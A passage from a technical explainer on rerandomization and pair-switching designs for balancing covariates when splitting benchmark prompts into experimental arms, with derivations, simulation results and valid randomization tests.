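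A threshold of 0.60 is strict. It limits the difference between the arms in any covariate to 0.77 of that difference's standard error under a plain draw. At most 53 of a category's 100 prompts can therefore go to one arm, whereas a plain draw would split a given category 59 to 41 or worse about one time in sixteen. The arms' average difficulty scores can differ by at most 0.06 standard deviations.

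### Why all accepted splits are equally likely

Let $N$ be the number of possible splits, so that each draw produces any particular split with probability $1/N$. For the procedure to end with the acceptable split $z$ on draw $k$, the first $k - 1$ draws must fail and the next must be $z$. Adding up over all values of $k$ gives

$$P(Z = z) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_a)^{k-1}\,\frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{p_a N}.$$

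Redrawing until a split meets the balance threshold gives every acceptable split the same probability, which is one divided by the number of acceptable splits. Statisticians call this method rejection sampling. In the six-prompt example, 12 splits have difficulty sums that differ by at most 3, so a rule that accepts only those splits gives each a probability of 1/12.

The reference distribution is therefore uniform over the acceptable set, and the theorem for known assignment distributions guarantees a valid test. The developer doesn't need to record how many draws she made, because a split accepted on the third draw has the same distribution as one accepted on the three-thousandth. She does need to record the covariates, the distance, the threshold and any fallback, such as taking the best split so far if 10,000 draws all fail. A fallback can produce splits outside the acceptable set, so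 the simulated draws have to follow the same fallback rule.

### How much precision a threshold buys

As with keeping the best of several draws, redrawing to a threshold lowers the variance of the difference in mean outcomes by the fraction $(1 - v)R^2$. Here $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the covariates explain, and $v$ is the share of covariate imbalance that remains. With $p$ covariates and a threshold of $a$, Morgan and Rubin show that

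$$v = \frac{P(\chi^2_{p+2} \le a)}{P(\chi^2_p \le a)}.$$

After rescaling, the $p$ covariate differences behave like independent standard normal variables whose squares add up to $M$. Capping $M$ lowers its average, and by symmetry each covariate accounts for an equal share of the reduction. So $v$ is the average of $M$ among accepted splits, divided by $p$, which equals the ratio above. The part of the outcome that the covariates don't predict is unaffected.

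If ten covariates explain half the variance in outcomes and the acceptance probability is 0.001, $v$ is 0.12 and the variance of the estimated difference falls by 44%. If 30% of sessions fail and each arm has 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference in failure rates falls from 3.7 percentage points to 2.8. To get the same precision from a plain random draw, the developer would need about 1,070 prompts instead of 600.

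The next table applies the formula to the seven covariates of the 600-prompt benchmark, again with a 30% failure rate.

| Acceptance probability | Threshold $a$ | Imbalance left, $v$ | Standard error if $R^2 = 0.2$ (points) | Standard error if $R^2 = 0.5$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain draw) | none | 1 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.29 | 3.47 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.13 | 3.40 | 2.82 |
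| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 3.37 | 2.73 |
| 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 3.36 | 2.69 |

The column for $R^2 = 0.2$ is more realistic for a pass-or-fail outcome. If half the prompts fail 10% of the time and the other half fail 50% of the time, knowing which half a prompt belongs to gives an $R^2$ of only 0.19. Even if the easy half never failed and the hard half failed 60% of the time, $R^2$ would be 0.43. A single pass or fail depends mostly on chance, even when the covariates are known. Covariates can explain more of the variation in graded scores or in averages over several runs.

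The formula assumes equal arms, approximately normal differences in means, and the same effect on every item. The last assumption is implausible for pass-or-fail outcomes unless the model change has no effect, because any other uniform effect would have to flip every outcome. Li, Ding and Rubin (2016), in *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments*, showed that in large samples the formula holds without the equal-effect assumption if $R^2$ is defined as the share of the estimate's variance that the covariate differences explain.

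The formula does not include the number of items, so the percentage gain from redrawing is the same for small and large benchmarks. A larger benchmark has smaller chance imbalances, but its standard errors shrink at the same rate, so an imbalance of a given size matters more.

### How strict the threshold can be

Common choices for the acceptance probability are 0.01 and 0.001, according to Ribeiro Junior and Branson. Few people go lower because each tenfold tightening multiplies the computing time by ten, while the gains in precision shrink. In the table, most of the reduction in standard error comes from the first tightening, from a plain draw to 0.1, and the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the standard error by at most 0.04 points. At 0.001, the developer needs about 1,000 draws for one acceptable split and about ten million for a test with 9,999 simulated splits. That is manageable for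 600 prompts, and faster search methods exist for harder cases.

With few items, a strict threshold can leave too few acceptable splits for a useful test. For 600 prompts, 0.1% of the equal splits is still more than $10^{176}$, but 16 prompts have only 12,870 equal splits, and 0.1% of those is about a dozen. Since all of them are equally likely, no one-sided p-value can be below about 1/12, or 0.08. Swapping the arms of any split gives another split with a difference of the same size under the null, so the smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.17. Neither test can reject at the 5% level, however large the effect.

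Morgan and Rubin advise caution when fewer than about 1,000 splits are acceptable. At an acceptance probability of 0.001, an experiment needs at least 24 separately assigned units to reach that number. If the 600 prompts came from 20 templates and every template had to stay in one arm, the developer would be assigning only 20 units. There would be 184,756 equal splits, of which about 185 (0.1%) would be acceptable.

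A small experiment can use a looser rule if it balances fewer covariates. With two covariates, accepting one draw in ten removes about 95% of the imbalance. This rule would leave nearly 1,300 acceptable splits of the 16 prompts above.

### Choosing covariates and scoring difficulty

Each extra covariate can raise $R^2$, but it also raises $v$, because a draw must balance more covariates to meet the same threshold. One useless covariate does little harm. If the difficulty score on the 600-prompt benchmark were pure noise, including it would raise $v$ from 0.05 to 0.07, and the developer would lose about 2% of the gain from her other covariates. Many useless covariates do much more harm. With 100 covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.001, $v$ is 0.59, and most of the possible gain is lost.

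When some covariates matter more than others, the developer can sort them into tiers with separate thresholds. Each later tier balances only what the earlier ones leave unexplained. For example, she could put difficulty in the first tier, category in the second and length in the third, accepting one draw in ten at each tier. The overall acceptance probability is still about 0.001, but the imbalance left in difficulty falls from 7% to 0.5%. The tradeoff is that about 22% of the imbalance in categories remains.

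The Mahalanobis distance compares only averages. Two arms can have the same average difficulty even if one contains mostly prompts of medium difficulty and the other a mixture of very easy and very hard ones. Adding the square of the difficulty score as an eighth covariate would make the distance reflect this difference.

A difficulty score can use any information that exists before the draw, such as the failure rates of older models on the same prompts or ratings by people who have seen only the prompts. The developer may not use the outcomes of the experiment itself. A pilot run is legitimate, but it uses up prompts that can't be repeated, and a small one may provide little information about difficulty.

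A language model can also produce the score. Gui and Kim (2025) tested this in *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design*, using data from four published experiments with people. They had GPT-4.1 predict each participant's outcome with and without the treatment, added the two predictions, paired participants with similar totals and randomized within each pair. Pairing on the total suits an experiment with equal arms, because participants with similar totals tend to have similar outcomes whichever arm they are in. Compared with simple randomization, the pairing reduced the mean squared error of the estimated effect by between 11% and 52%.

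Those figures are probably too high because each simulated experiment drew its participants from the original data with replacement. The same person often appeared more than once, and two copies of one person make a perfect pair. In a sample of 1,000, more than half the participants could be paired with a copy of themselves. This would also explain why pairing on all the covariates beat regression by about half in all four experiments.

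*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) used model-written scores in the analysis instead of the assignment. In an experiment on whether free access raises a scientific paper's citations, GPT-4o-mini scored papers from their titles and abstracts. For papers in the journal *Science*, these scores improved precision as much as nearly 50% more data would have. Model scores gave no improvement in a study of reoffending, and only the equivalent of about 3% more data in a trial of an algebra curriculum, which already had a strong pretest. The large gain came where the model could read text that the other covariates did not capture. Benchmark prompts are also text, so model scores may help there too, but the paper did not test how well a model predicts the difficulty of prompts.

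How the developer asks a model for scores affects whether they are usable. When Lowe and colleagues asked the model whether each defendant would reoffend, it answered no for every one. They got usable scores by showing it two cases at a time, asking which was more likely to reoffend, and counting how often it picked each case. They asked about each pair in both orders because the model was slightly more likely to pick whichever case came first. Comparing all pairs of 600 prompts in both orders would take 359,400 queries, but comparing only prompts in the same category would take 59,400. If the model refuses to score some prompts, the developer can fill in a fixed value and add a covariate that marks those scores as missing.

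Lowe and colleagues worry that a model may have seen the results of an old experiment during training. Its scores could then reflect the treatment each unit received, which would bias the estimate. The developer can rule this out by storing the scores before she draws the split, because the scores can't depend on a split that doesn't exist yet, even if the model has memorized how other systems did on the same prompts.

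### Confidence intervals after redrawing

A p-value doesn't measure how large an effect is, so the developer will usually want an interval as well. The ordinary 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is too wide after redrawing because its formula doesn't include the extra precision. Redrawing also makes the estimated standard error slightly larger. The total variation in outcomes under the null is fixed, so making the arms' averages more alike leaves more variation within each arm, which is what the formula uses.

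On the 600-prompt benchmark with $R^2 = 0.5$ and an acceptance probability of 0.001, the ordinary interval extends 7.3 points on either side of the estimate, although 5.4 would be enough. It contains the true difference about 99% of the time, compared with 97% when $R^2 = 0.2$.

Li and colleagues found the correct distribution for large samples. The error of the estimate, multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, behaves like

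$$\sqrt{V}\left(\sqrt{1 - R^2}\;\varepsilon + \sqrt{R^2}\;L\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance under a plain draw. The first term, with a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$, is the part of the error that the covariates don't predict. The second is the part that they do predict. The variable $L$ is one coordinate of a $p$-dimensional standard normal vector whose squared length is at most $a$, so it can never exceed $\sqrt{a}$ in size. To build an interval, the analyst estimates $V$ and $R^2$ from the data, simulates many values of the expression, and uses their 2.5% and 97.5% points in place of the normal ones. The interval is for the average effect and allows the effect to differ between items. Turning a randomization test into an interval normally requires assuming that the effect is the same for every item.

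To test these intervals, Li and colleagues simulated outcomes for 974 students from a Canadian trial, 118 of whom received the treatment. They balanced 15 covariates in three tiers. Their intervals had close to the intended coverage, while the ordinary ones were far too wide. At the real data's $R^2$ of 0.23, redrawing helped as much as adding about 24% more students. At an $R^2$ of 0.5, it helped as much as adding 80% more.

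The intervals of Li and colleagues are less trustworthy in small experiments. Zhang and Johansson (2019), in *A Comparison of Methods of Inference in Randomized Experiments*, compared them with regression-based and Bayesian alternatives on 12,800 simulated datasets of 50 to 400 units, drawing 2,000 acceptable splits for each. At 400 units, all the methods gave intervals about 80% as long as the ordinary interval. At smaller sizes the intervals differed substantially, and those of Li and colleagues were among the shortest. Zhang and Johansson conclude that some of the alternatives work better in small and moderate samples.

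A likely reason is overfitting. In an arm of 25 units, ten covariates unrelated to the outcome will appear to explain about 42% of its variance, on average. An interval that relies on this estimate will be too short. A randomization test is safer for a small experiment because it doesn't need to estimate $R^2$.

### Blocking first

Cochran first responded to Rubin's question by asking why Rubin hadn't blocked. Blocking means splitting each category separately. On the 600-prompt benchmark, 50 of the 100 prompts in each category go to each arm, and all such splits are equally likely. This balances the categories exactly and needs no redrawing. Blocking gets harder with more covariates, because six categories, five difficulty levels and five length levels make 150 blocks, averaging four prompts each.

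Morgan and Rubin recommend using both methods, with blocks for the most important covariates and redrawing for the rest. In this example, that is clearly better than redrawing alone. Blocking on category leaves only difficulty and length to balance. With two covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.01, $v$ is about 0.005, compared with 0.07 when redrawing on all seven covariates with an acceptance probability of 0.001. Combining the methods therefore gives better balance with a tenth of the computing. The simulated splits in the test must then use the same blocks and threshold.

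### Anticlustering

Anticlustering divides items into groups that are as similar to one another as possible, the opposite of cluster analysis. Papenberg and Angelike (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Comparison of Minimization, Rerandomization, and Anticlustering for Creating Experimental Conditions*, used a version that starts from a random split, goes through the items one at a time, and swaps each with an item in another arm if that improves balance. It needs no threshold and works directly with three or more arms, for which the theory of redrawing is less developed.

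They compared anticlustering with redrawing at an acceptance probability of 0.001 and with minimization, which assigns items one at a time as they arrive, each to the arm that keeps the two arms most alike. With one covariate, anticlustering and redrawing both removed nearly all the imbalance. When five irrelevant covariates also had to be balanced, the standard deviation of the imbalance in the relevant covariate was 0.03 under anticlustering, 0.05 under redrawing, 0.11 under minimization and 0.22 under plain random assignment.

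The drawback of anticlustering is that nobody has worked out how likely it is to produce each split. Papenberg and Angelike say that a randomization test for it has yet to be developed. In principle, though, analysts can get a valid test by rerunning the whole procedure from fresh random starts, as long as they keep the exact code. A test that treats all well-balanced splits as equally likely isn't guaranteed to be valid for anticlustering. For redrawing to a threshold, the two tests are the same.

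### Regression adjustment and what redrawing adds to it

Instead of balancing covariates beforehand, the analyst can correct for imbalance afterwards with a regression of the outcome on the arm and the covariates. This is the most serious rival to redrawing, since it needs no special assignment procedure. Morgan and Rubin give a formula for comparing the two. After a plain draw with Mahalanobis distance $M$, regression lowers the variance by the fraction

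$$R^2 - \frac{M}{n}(1 - R^2).$$

The second term accounts for the variance added by estimating how strongly each covariate affects the outcome. With seven covariates, $M$ is about 7 in a typical plain draw. If $R^2$ is 0.2, regression lowers the variance by 19.1% with 600 prompts, slightly more than the 18.7% from redrawing at 0.001. With 50 prompts, regression lowers it by only 9%, while redrawing still lowers it by close to 19%.

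In large samples, redrawing adds no precision if the analyst uses a regression that includes every covariate used for the redrawing. Ribeiro Junior and Branson checked smaller samples by simulation, with ten correlated covariates, an acceptance probability of 0.01 and between 100 and 10,000 units. Redrawing did not noticeably improve the precision of linear regression at any sample size. The formula above suggests a gain of about 7% at 100 units, but each comparison used only 1,000 splits per design, so a difference that small could easily have gone unnoticed. Redrawing did make adjustment by random forest, a machine-learning method that learns more slowly from small samples, more precise, especially with few units. The improvement was much smaller when the outcome did not depend roughly linearly on the covariates.

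Papenberg and Angelike reached a similar conclusion using about a million simulated datasets, each with 20 to 300 people. The table shows their results for redrawing and plain random assignment. Power is the share of real effects that the test detected.

| Assignment | Analysis | Power | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | t-test | 67.0% | 5.1% |
| Redrawing | t-test | 66.9% | 2.9% |
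| Plain random | Regression | 71.2% | 5.1% |
| Redrawing | Regression | 72.1% | 5.1% |

Redrawing followed by an ordinary t-test detected no more effects than a plain draw, even though the estimates were more precise, because the t-test still uses the wide standard error. Regression raised power by about four percentage points, and redrawing added less than one point to that. Most of this addition came from datasets with five irrelevant covariates, where redrawing raised the power of regression from 70.6% to 72.0%, compared with a rise from 71.9% to 72.3% in datasets without them. This fits the formula, because irrelevant covariates make $M$ larger without raising $R^2$, and redrawing keeps $M$ small. The study did not include a randomization test that repeats the redrawing, which would have used the extra precision without regression.

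Redrawing also makes different analyses of the same experiment agree more closely, a benefit that power does not measure. In large samples, it multiplies the average squared gap between the simple difference in means and the regression estimate by $v$, which is 0.07 on the 600-prompt benchmark at an acceptance probability of 0.001. In simulations, Ribeiro Junior and Branson also found closer agreement among regression, random forests and neural networks, and between analyses using all the covariates and those using a selected few.

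Closer agreement leaves less room for choosing an analysis by its result. An analyst who tries every subset of covariates and reports the smallest p-value will normally get too many false positives. The review cites a proof by Lu and Ding that, in large samples, this search no longer pushes the false positive rate above the stated level if the experimenter has balanced all the covariates strictly enough. That matters for a developer testing her own model who wants it to pass. Redrawing also helps by balancing covariates that the people analysing the data lack and so can't adjust for, such as difficulty scores the company will not release.

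## Swapping pairs of items until the split is balanced

Redrawing until a split meets a balance threshold is slow when few splits pass. At an acceptance probability of 0.001, a randomization test with 1,000 reference splits needs about a million draws, and each draw starts from scratch even if the last one nearly passed. *Pair-switching rerandomization* (Zhu and Liu, 2021) instead starts from one random split and improves it by exchanging items between the arms. This is much faster, but acceptable splits are no longer all equally likely, so the test needs a different reference distribution.

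The time saved by swapping matters most when the threshold is strict. Lu, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Fast Rerandomization for Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments*, timed both methods in compiled code on the Canadian trial with 974 students. At an acceptance probability of 0.001, 10,000 splits took 194 seconds by redrawing and 1.3 seconds by swapping. Most developers could wait three minutes, but removing 99% of the imbalance in ten covariates requires an acceptance probability of about one in a billion, which makes redrawing infeasible.

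### The swapping procedure

As before, $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of a split and $a$ is the threshold. The procedure has one more setting, $\gamma$, which controls how readily it moves to a less balanced split.

1. Draw a split at random. If $M \le a$, use it.
2. Otherwise, pick one item at random from each arm and work out the distance $M^*$ that would result from swapping them.
3. If $M^* \le M$, make the swap. If $M^* > M$, make it with probability $(M/M^*)^{\gamma}$, and otherwise leave the split as it is.
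4. Stop at the first split with $M \le a$. Until then, return to step 2.

Evaluating a swap takes little computation because it doesn't require recomputing the covariate means over all $n$ items. With equal arms, moving item $i$ out of the variant's arm and item $j$ into it changes the vector of differences in covariate means from $d$ to $d + \frac{4}{n}(x_j - x_i)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two items' covariates.

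Accepting some swaps that raise $M$ keeps the search from getting stuck at a split that no single swap can improve. The search accepts every swap when $\gamma = 0$ and no swap that raises $M$ when $\gamma$ is infinite. Zhu and Liu use $\gamma = 10$ by default. At that value, the search accepts a swap that would raise $M$ from 2.0 to 2.1 61% of the time, and one that would raise it from 2.0 to 3.0 1.7% of the time. They got similar results with 20, 50 and 100.

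Suppose eight prompts have difficulties 1 to 8, each arm gets four, and the developer accepts only splits where the difficulties in each arm add up to the same total. If the totals differ by $D$, then $M = D^2/48$. One run might go as follows.

| Swap | Variant's prompts after the swap | Difference in sums | $M$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | {1,2,4,7} | 8 | 1.33 | Not acceptable |
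| 4 for 3 | {1,2,3,7} | 10 | 2.08 | Worse, 1% chance of going ahead; refused |
| 2 for 3 | {1,3,4,7} | 6 | 0.75 | Better, made |
| 7 for 8 | {1,3,4,8} | 4 | 0.33 | Better, made |
| 4 for 6 | {1,3,6,8} | 0 | 0 | Acceptable, stop |

### Why some acceptable splits are likelier

Of the 70 ways to divide the eight prompts into two arms of four, eight give equal difficulty sums. Redrawing would give each of these eight splits a probability of 12.5%. Under pair-switching with $\gamma = 10$, their probabilities range from 9.0% to 14.7%. The table lists four of the splits. The other four are the same splits with the arms exchanged, and have the same probabilities.

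| Acceptable split | Splits one swap away whose sums differ by 2 | Probability under redrawing | Probability under pair-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3,6,8} | 6 | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| {1,4,6,7} | 5 | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| {1,4,5,8} | 4 | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| {1,2,7,8} | 2 | 12.5% | 9.0% |

The search often passes through a split that is almost balanced, and it stops at the first acceptable split it meets. An acceptable split surrounded by many near misses is therefore easier to reach. (The six prompts used earlier would not show this, because one swap can turn any split of six into any other or its mirror image.)

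In larger experiments the departure from equal probabilities seems to be small but detectable. Zhu and Liu's simulations with 50 units and ten covariates gave an average $M$ of 1.18 for pair-switching and 1.22 for redrawing. Lu and colleagues drew 10,000 splits by each method, tested whether the two sets of distances had the same distribution, and repeated this 100 times. In some settings, many of the tests found a difference. The large-sample confidence intervals described earlier assume equally likely splits, so they don't directly apply to pair-switching. Lu and colleagues have a modified version of pair-switching that restores equal probabilities.

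### A valid test from fresh runs

A randomization test is valid under any assignment distribution if the reference splits come from that same distribution. Nobody has a usable formula for the probability of each split under pair-switching, but the developer can sample splits by running the procedure again. Each reference run needs its own random start and swaps. The ranking argument for rerun draws then applies unchanged.

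Zhu and Liu run their procedure once to assign the units and 1,000 more times for the test. Their p-value omits the 1s usually added to the numerator and denominator. This makes little difference with 1,000 reruns, but including them takes no extra work.

For a related method, Krieger, Azriel and Kapelner (2016), in *Nearly Random Designs with Greatly Improved Balance*, recommend running the procedure $R + 1$ times before the experiment, choosing one of the resulting splits at random for the experiment, and keeping the other $R$ for the test. The developer then has her reference splits even if she later loses the code. The choice must be random. If she instead picks the best balanced of the $R + 1$ splits, each reference split must also be the best balanced of $R + 1$ fresh runs.

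If she plans to rerun the procedure later, she has to keep:

- the covariate values used for the assignment
- the arm sizes, the threshold and $\gamma$
- the code, including how it draws the first split and picks swaps
- the stopping rule, including any limit on the number of swaps and what happens when a run reaches it.

The covariate values are easy to overlook. Zhu and Liu describe a clinical trial that takes baseline measurements on days 0 and 1 and treats patients on day 4, by which time a patient's blood pressure may have changed. The test remains valid if it uses the earlier values throughout. Similarly, a developer who improves her difficulty scores after assigning the items should still use the old scores to generate reference splits.

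Drawing the reference splits by redrawing to the same threshold breaks the test's validity guarantee, even though every split still meets the balance rule. Suppose prompts 1, 3, 6 and 8 fail under either model, and the test statistic is the number of failures in the variant's arm. A test that treats the eight acceptable splits as equally likely gives {1,3,6,8} a p-value of 0.125. Pair-switching produces that split 14.7% of the time, so a test at the 12.5% level rejects a true null 14.7% of the time. If prompts 1, 2, 7 and 8 fail instead, the same test rejects only 9.0% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.078, so for any statistic at any level, the rejection rate under a true null can exceed the nominal level by at most 7.8 percentage points. A developer with 600 prompts has no such bound to rely on, and with pair-switching the correct reference splits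 also take less computation to produce.

### Bias and precision

With equal arms, the difference in means is still an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Every split has the same $M$ as its mirror image, and the chance of each swap depends only on the distances before and after it. Each sequence of swaps therefore has a mirror sequence with the same probability, and a split is exactly as likely as its mirror image. It follows that every item has a probability of 1/2 of going to the variant, so the expected difference in means is

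$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}Y_i(1) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}Y_i(0) = \tau.$$

The argument fails when the arms differ in size, because exchanging them gives a split that the procedure cannot produce. The randomization test doesn't need this symmetry and remains valid.

Zhu and Liu also prove that, with $p$ covariates, pair-switching lowers the variance of the difference in means by at least the fraction

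$$\left(1 - \frac{a}{p}\right)R^2$$

compared with a plain random draw. The reasoning is close to Morgan and Rubin's: $M$ is never above $a$ in an accepted split, so if the covariates share the remaining imbalance equally, each keeps at most $a/p$ of what it had. With ten covariates, an $R^2$ of 0.5 and a threshold that accepts one random draw in a thousand, the bound is 42.6%, compared with 44% for redrawing. For the seven covariates of the 600-prompt benchmark and an $R^2$ of 0.2, it is 18.3%, compared with 18.7%.

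The theorem assumes arms of equal size, the same effect on every item, and normally distributed differences in means. The proof also assumes that swapping affects all the rescaled covariates alike, which is plausible for bell-shaped covariates but less certain for category indicators. In a simulation based on a trial with 20 treated patients and 10 controls, pair-switching lowered the variance by 32.0%, less than the formula's minimum of 38.6%. Simulation noise could explain the shortfall, but the theorem didn't apply to this trial because the arms were unequal.

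### Simulated power and run time

Zhu and Liu compared pair-switching with a plain random draw, redrawing to a threshold, and Krieger and colleagues' greedy pair-switching. The greedy method checks every possible swap between the arms, makes the one that improves balance most, and repeats until no swap helps. The simulated experiments had 30, 50 or 100 units and ten covariates that explained half the variance in outcomes. Redrawing and pair-switching used a threshold with an acceptance probability of 0.001. Each figure for false rejections or power comes from 1,000 replications of a randomization test at the 5% level, and power is for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

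| Units | Assignment | False rejections | Power | Seconds per 1,000 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Plain random | 5.3% | 11% | 0.2 |
| 30 | Greedy switching | 4.3% | 17% | 18.5 |
| 30 | Redrawing | 4.6% | 17% | 120.1 |
| 30 | Pair-switching | 4.2% | 15% | 5.2 |
| 50 | Plain random | 4.2% | 16% | 0.2 |
| 50 | Greedy switching | 4.9% | 30% | 64.9 |
| 50 | Redrawing | 3.8% | 26% | 83.6 |
| 50 | Pair-switching | 4.0% | 24% | 3.6 |
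| 100 | Plain random | 6.2% | 31% | 0.2 |
| 100 | Greedy switching | 4.8% | 55% | 351.0 |
| 100 | Redrawing | 6.2% | 50% | 69.8 |
| 100 | Pair-switching | 4.9% | 50% | 3.2 |

With 1,000 replications, a true rate of 5% usually produces an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%, and all twelve false rejection rates are in that range. Pair-switching had about the same power as redrawing and was 22 to 23 times faster. It examined an average of 39 to 70 candidate splits to find an acceptable one, while redrawing examined 1,296 to 2,435. The speed advantage shrinks in larger experiments, to about 11 times with 500 units and 5 times with 2,000.

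The benefit of balancing was smaller when the covariates explained only 20% of the variance, which is more typical of pass-or-fail outcomes. With 100 units, power was 28% for a plain draw and 33% for pair-switching. With 30 units, all three balancing methods made confidence intervals 7% to 9% wider than a plain draw. Zhu and Liu generated only one dataset for each setting, so the wider intervals may have been due to chance. But balancing ten covariates among 30 units also leaves fewer ways for splits to differ, so variation that the covariates don't explain has more influence on the estimate. Balancing then helps only if the covariates explain more than about a third of the variance in the actual outcomes, which is what ten irrelevant covariates would explain by chance. A developer with 30 tasks would do better to balance two or three good covariates than ten.

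### Why greedier balancing gained little

The greedy method balances the groups far better than using a threshold does. In one set of runs by Krieger and colleagues with 100 subjects and one covariate, one to five swaps reduced the difference in means to less than 0.00005 standard deviations. In Zhu and Liu's simulations with 100 units, the average $M$ was 10.0 for a plain draw, 1.2 for both redrawing and pair-switching, and 0.09 for greedy switching.

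That extra balance can make the estimate only slightly more precise. When ten covariates explain half the variance, redrawing at 0.001 lowers the variance of the estimate to 56% of its value under a plain draw. Perfect balance would lower it to 50%, because the covariates don't explain the other half, and the standard error would fall by a further 5.5%. Greedy switching came close to this limit with 100 units. Its confidence intervals were 5% shorter than those of pair-switching, and the table suggests that it gained a few points of power. But it took 110 times as long, since each step with 100 units checks 2,500 swaps. With 600 prompts, each step would check 90,000.

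*Improving the Power of the Randomization Test* (2020) reports a similar pattern. In its simulations, redrawing and greedy switching had the highest power when the covariate was related to the outcome, well above a plain random draw. Pair matching had less power than either with small samples, but with 200 units the difference was too small to see.

Krieger and colleagues call their splits nearly random because, with about 200 subjects or more, the chance that two given subjects share an arm is almost the same as under a plain random draw. This doesn't justify a test that treats all equal-sized splits as equally likely. Such a test would still be too cautious when the covariates predict the outcome.

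### Reference splits from a single chain

Instead of starting again each time, a developer might keep swapping from the actual split and record each split along the way. This sequence is a Markov chain because each state depends only on the one before. Ramdas and colleagues point out that successive states of a chain are neither independent of the starting point nor exchangeable with it, meaning that reordering the states changes their joint distribution.

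This can badly inflate the false rejection rate. If the test statistic changes only a little with each swap, it drifts like a random walk, which is much more likely to be at its highest point at the start than at a given step in the middle. A walk of 99 symmetric steps has a 5.7% chance of never rising above its start. The p-value is then 1/100, so a test at the 1% level rejects a true null 5.7% of the time. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, notes that in some natural examples a test at level $\alpha$ falsely rejects with probability of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

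*Generalized Monte-Carlo Significance Tests* (Besag and Clifford, 1989) gives two ways to get an exact test from dependent draws. In the parallel method, the analyst runs the chain backwards for $L$ steps from the actual split to a hidden split, the hub. She then makes many separate forward runs of $L$ steps from the hub and uses their endpoints as reference splits. Under the null, the actual split is distributed like the endpoint of a forward run from the hub. Given the hub, the actual and reference splits are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, so the actual split is equally likely to have any rank among them.

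The serial method puts the actual split at a random position in one long chain. To get $B$ reference splits, the analyst picks a position from 0 to $B$ at random, then runs the chain backwards to fill the earlier positions and forwards to fill the later ones. Under the null, the finished sequence has the same distribution whichever position she picked, so the actual split is no more likely to be extreme than any other. Both methods use the p-value with the added 1s.

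These methods require a chain that preserves the assignment distribution, meaning that a split drawn from that distribution still follows it after each step. Such a chain is easy to build when the assignment method is to redraw until the split meets a balance threshold. The analyst proposes a random swap, makes it if the new split is still acceptable, and otherwise keeps the current split. Each move between two acceptable splits is then as likely as its reverse, so acceptable splits that start out equally likely remain so, and the analyst can use the same steps to run the chain backwards. A developer who has already assigned her prompts by redrawing can therefore test the result without another million draws. The test is valid even if the chain can't reach every acceptable split.

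Slow chains do reduce power, because the reference splits stay close to the actual one. Howes calculates the loss for a normally distributed statistic. Suppose the effect is two standard deviations, which an ideal one-sided 5% test detects 64% of the time. If states $L$ steps apart have a correlation of 0.9, the parallel method detects it only 22% of the time, however many reference draws the analyst makes. The p-value also depends on which hub she happened to reach, so two analysts with the same data can get different p-values. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) also raises this problem, and shows that some simulated draws still provide a guarantee weaker than exact validity when they are not exchangeable with the data.

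Besag and Clifford's methods don't carry over directly to pair-switching rerandomization. Pair switching stops at the first acceptable split, so its assignment distribution has no simple formula from which to build a suitable Markov chain. Fresh runs remain the practical choice, and because each run tries only a few dozen candidate splits, a faster method would save little time.

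## Swapping pairs while keeping accepted splits equally likely

Ordinary pair-switching stops at the first acceptable split it finds, so it produces easily reached splits more often than others. In February 2026, Lu and colleagues published a modified version that aims to give every acceptable split the same probability, as redrawing does, at close to the speed of pair-switching. It keeps swapping for longer, until it produces each split with a known relative probability, and then discards splits at random to make those probabilities equal.

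### What a long chain of swaps converges to

The swap rule is the same as before, with the exponent $\gamma$ written as $1/T$. Lu and colleagues call $T$ the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the chain more likely to move to a worse split. But the chain now keeps running after it reaches an acceptable split.

Suppose splits $z$ and $z'$ are one swap apart, and the arms hold $n_1$ and $n_0$ items. The chain proposes that particular swap with probability $1/(n_1 n_0)$ from either side, so it moves from $z$ to $z'$ with probability

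$$P(z \to z') = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{M(z)}{M(z')}\right)^{1/T}\right\}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $M(z)^{-1/T}$ gives

$$M(z)^{-1/T}\,P(z \to z') = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\min\left\{M(z)^{-1/T},\, M(z')^{-1/T}\right\}.$$

The right-hand side stays the same if $z$ and $z'$ trade places. So if the chain is at each split $z$ with probability $\pi(z) \propto M(z)^{-1/T}$, it moves from $z$ to $z'$ as often as from $z'$ to $z$. This property, called detailed balance, keeps $\pi$ unchanged from step to step. Swaps can turn any split into any other, and the chain can return to a split in two steps or in three, so it doesn't cycle with a fixed period. It therefore converges to $\pi$ from any starting split.

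To cancel the preference for balance, the developer runs the chain for a large fixed number of steps and looks at where it ends. If $M > a$, she discards the split. If $M \le a$, she accepts it with probability $(M/a)^{1/T}$. After a rejection she starts a new chain. The probability of ending at an acceptable split and accepting it is proportional to

$$M^{-1/T}\left(\frac{M}{a}\right)^{1/T} = a^{-1/T},$$

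which is the same for every acceptable split.

In the six-prompt example, suppose the developer accepts splits whose difficulty sums differ by 1 or 3. Lu and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.8 divided by the number of covariates, so $T = 1.8$ because difficulty is the only covariate. In the long run, the chain visits a split with a difference of 1 about 3.4 times as often as one with a difference of 3. The acceptance step keeps the first kind of split 29.5% of the time and always keeps the second, which makes the two equally likely.

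### The fast version and its missing guarantee

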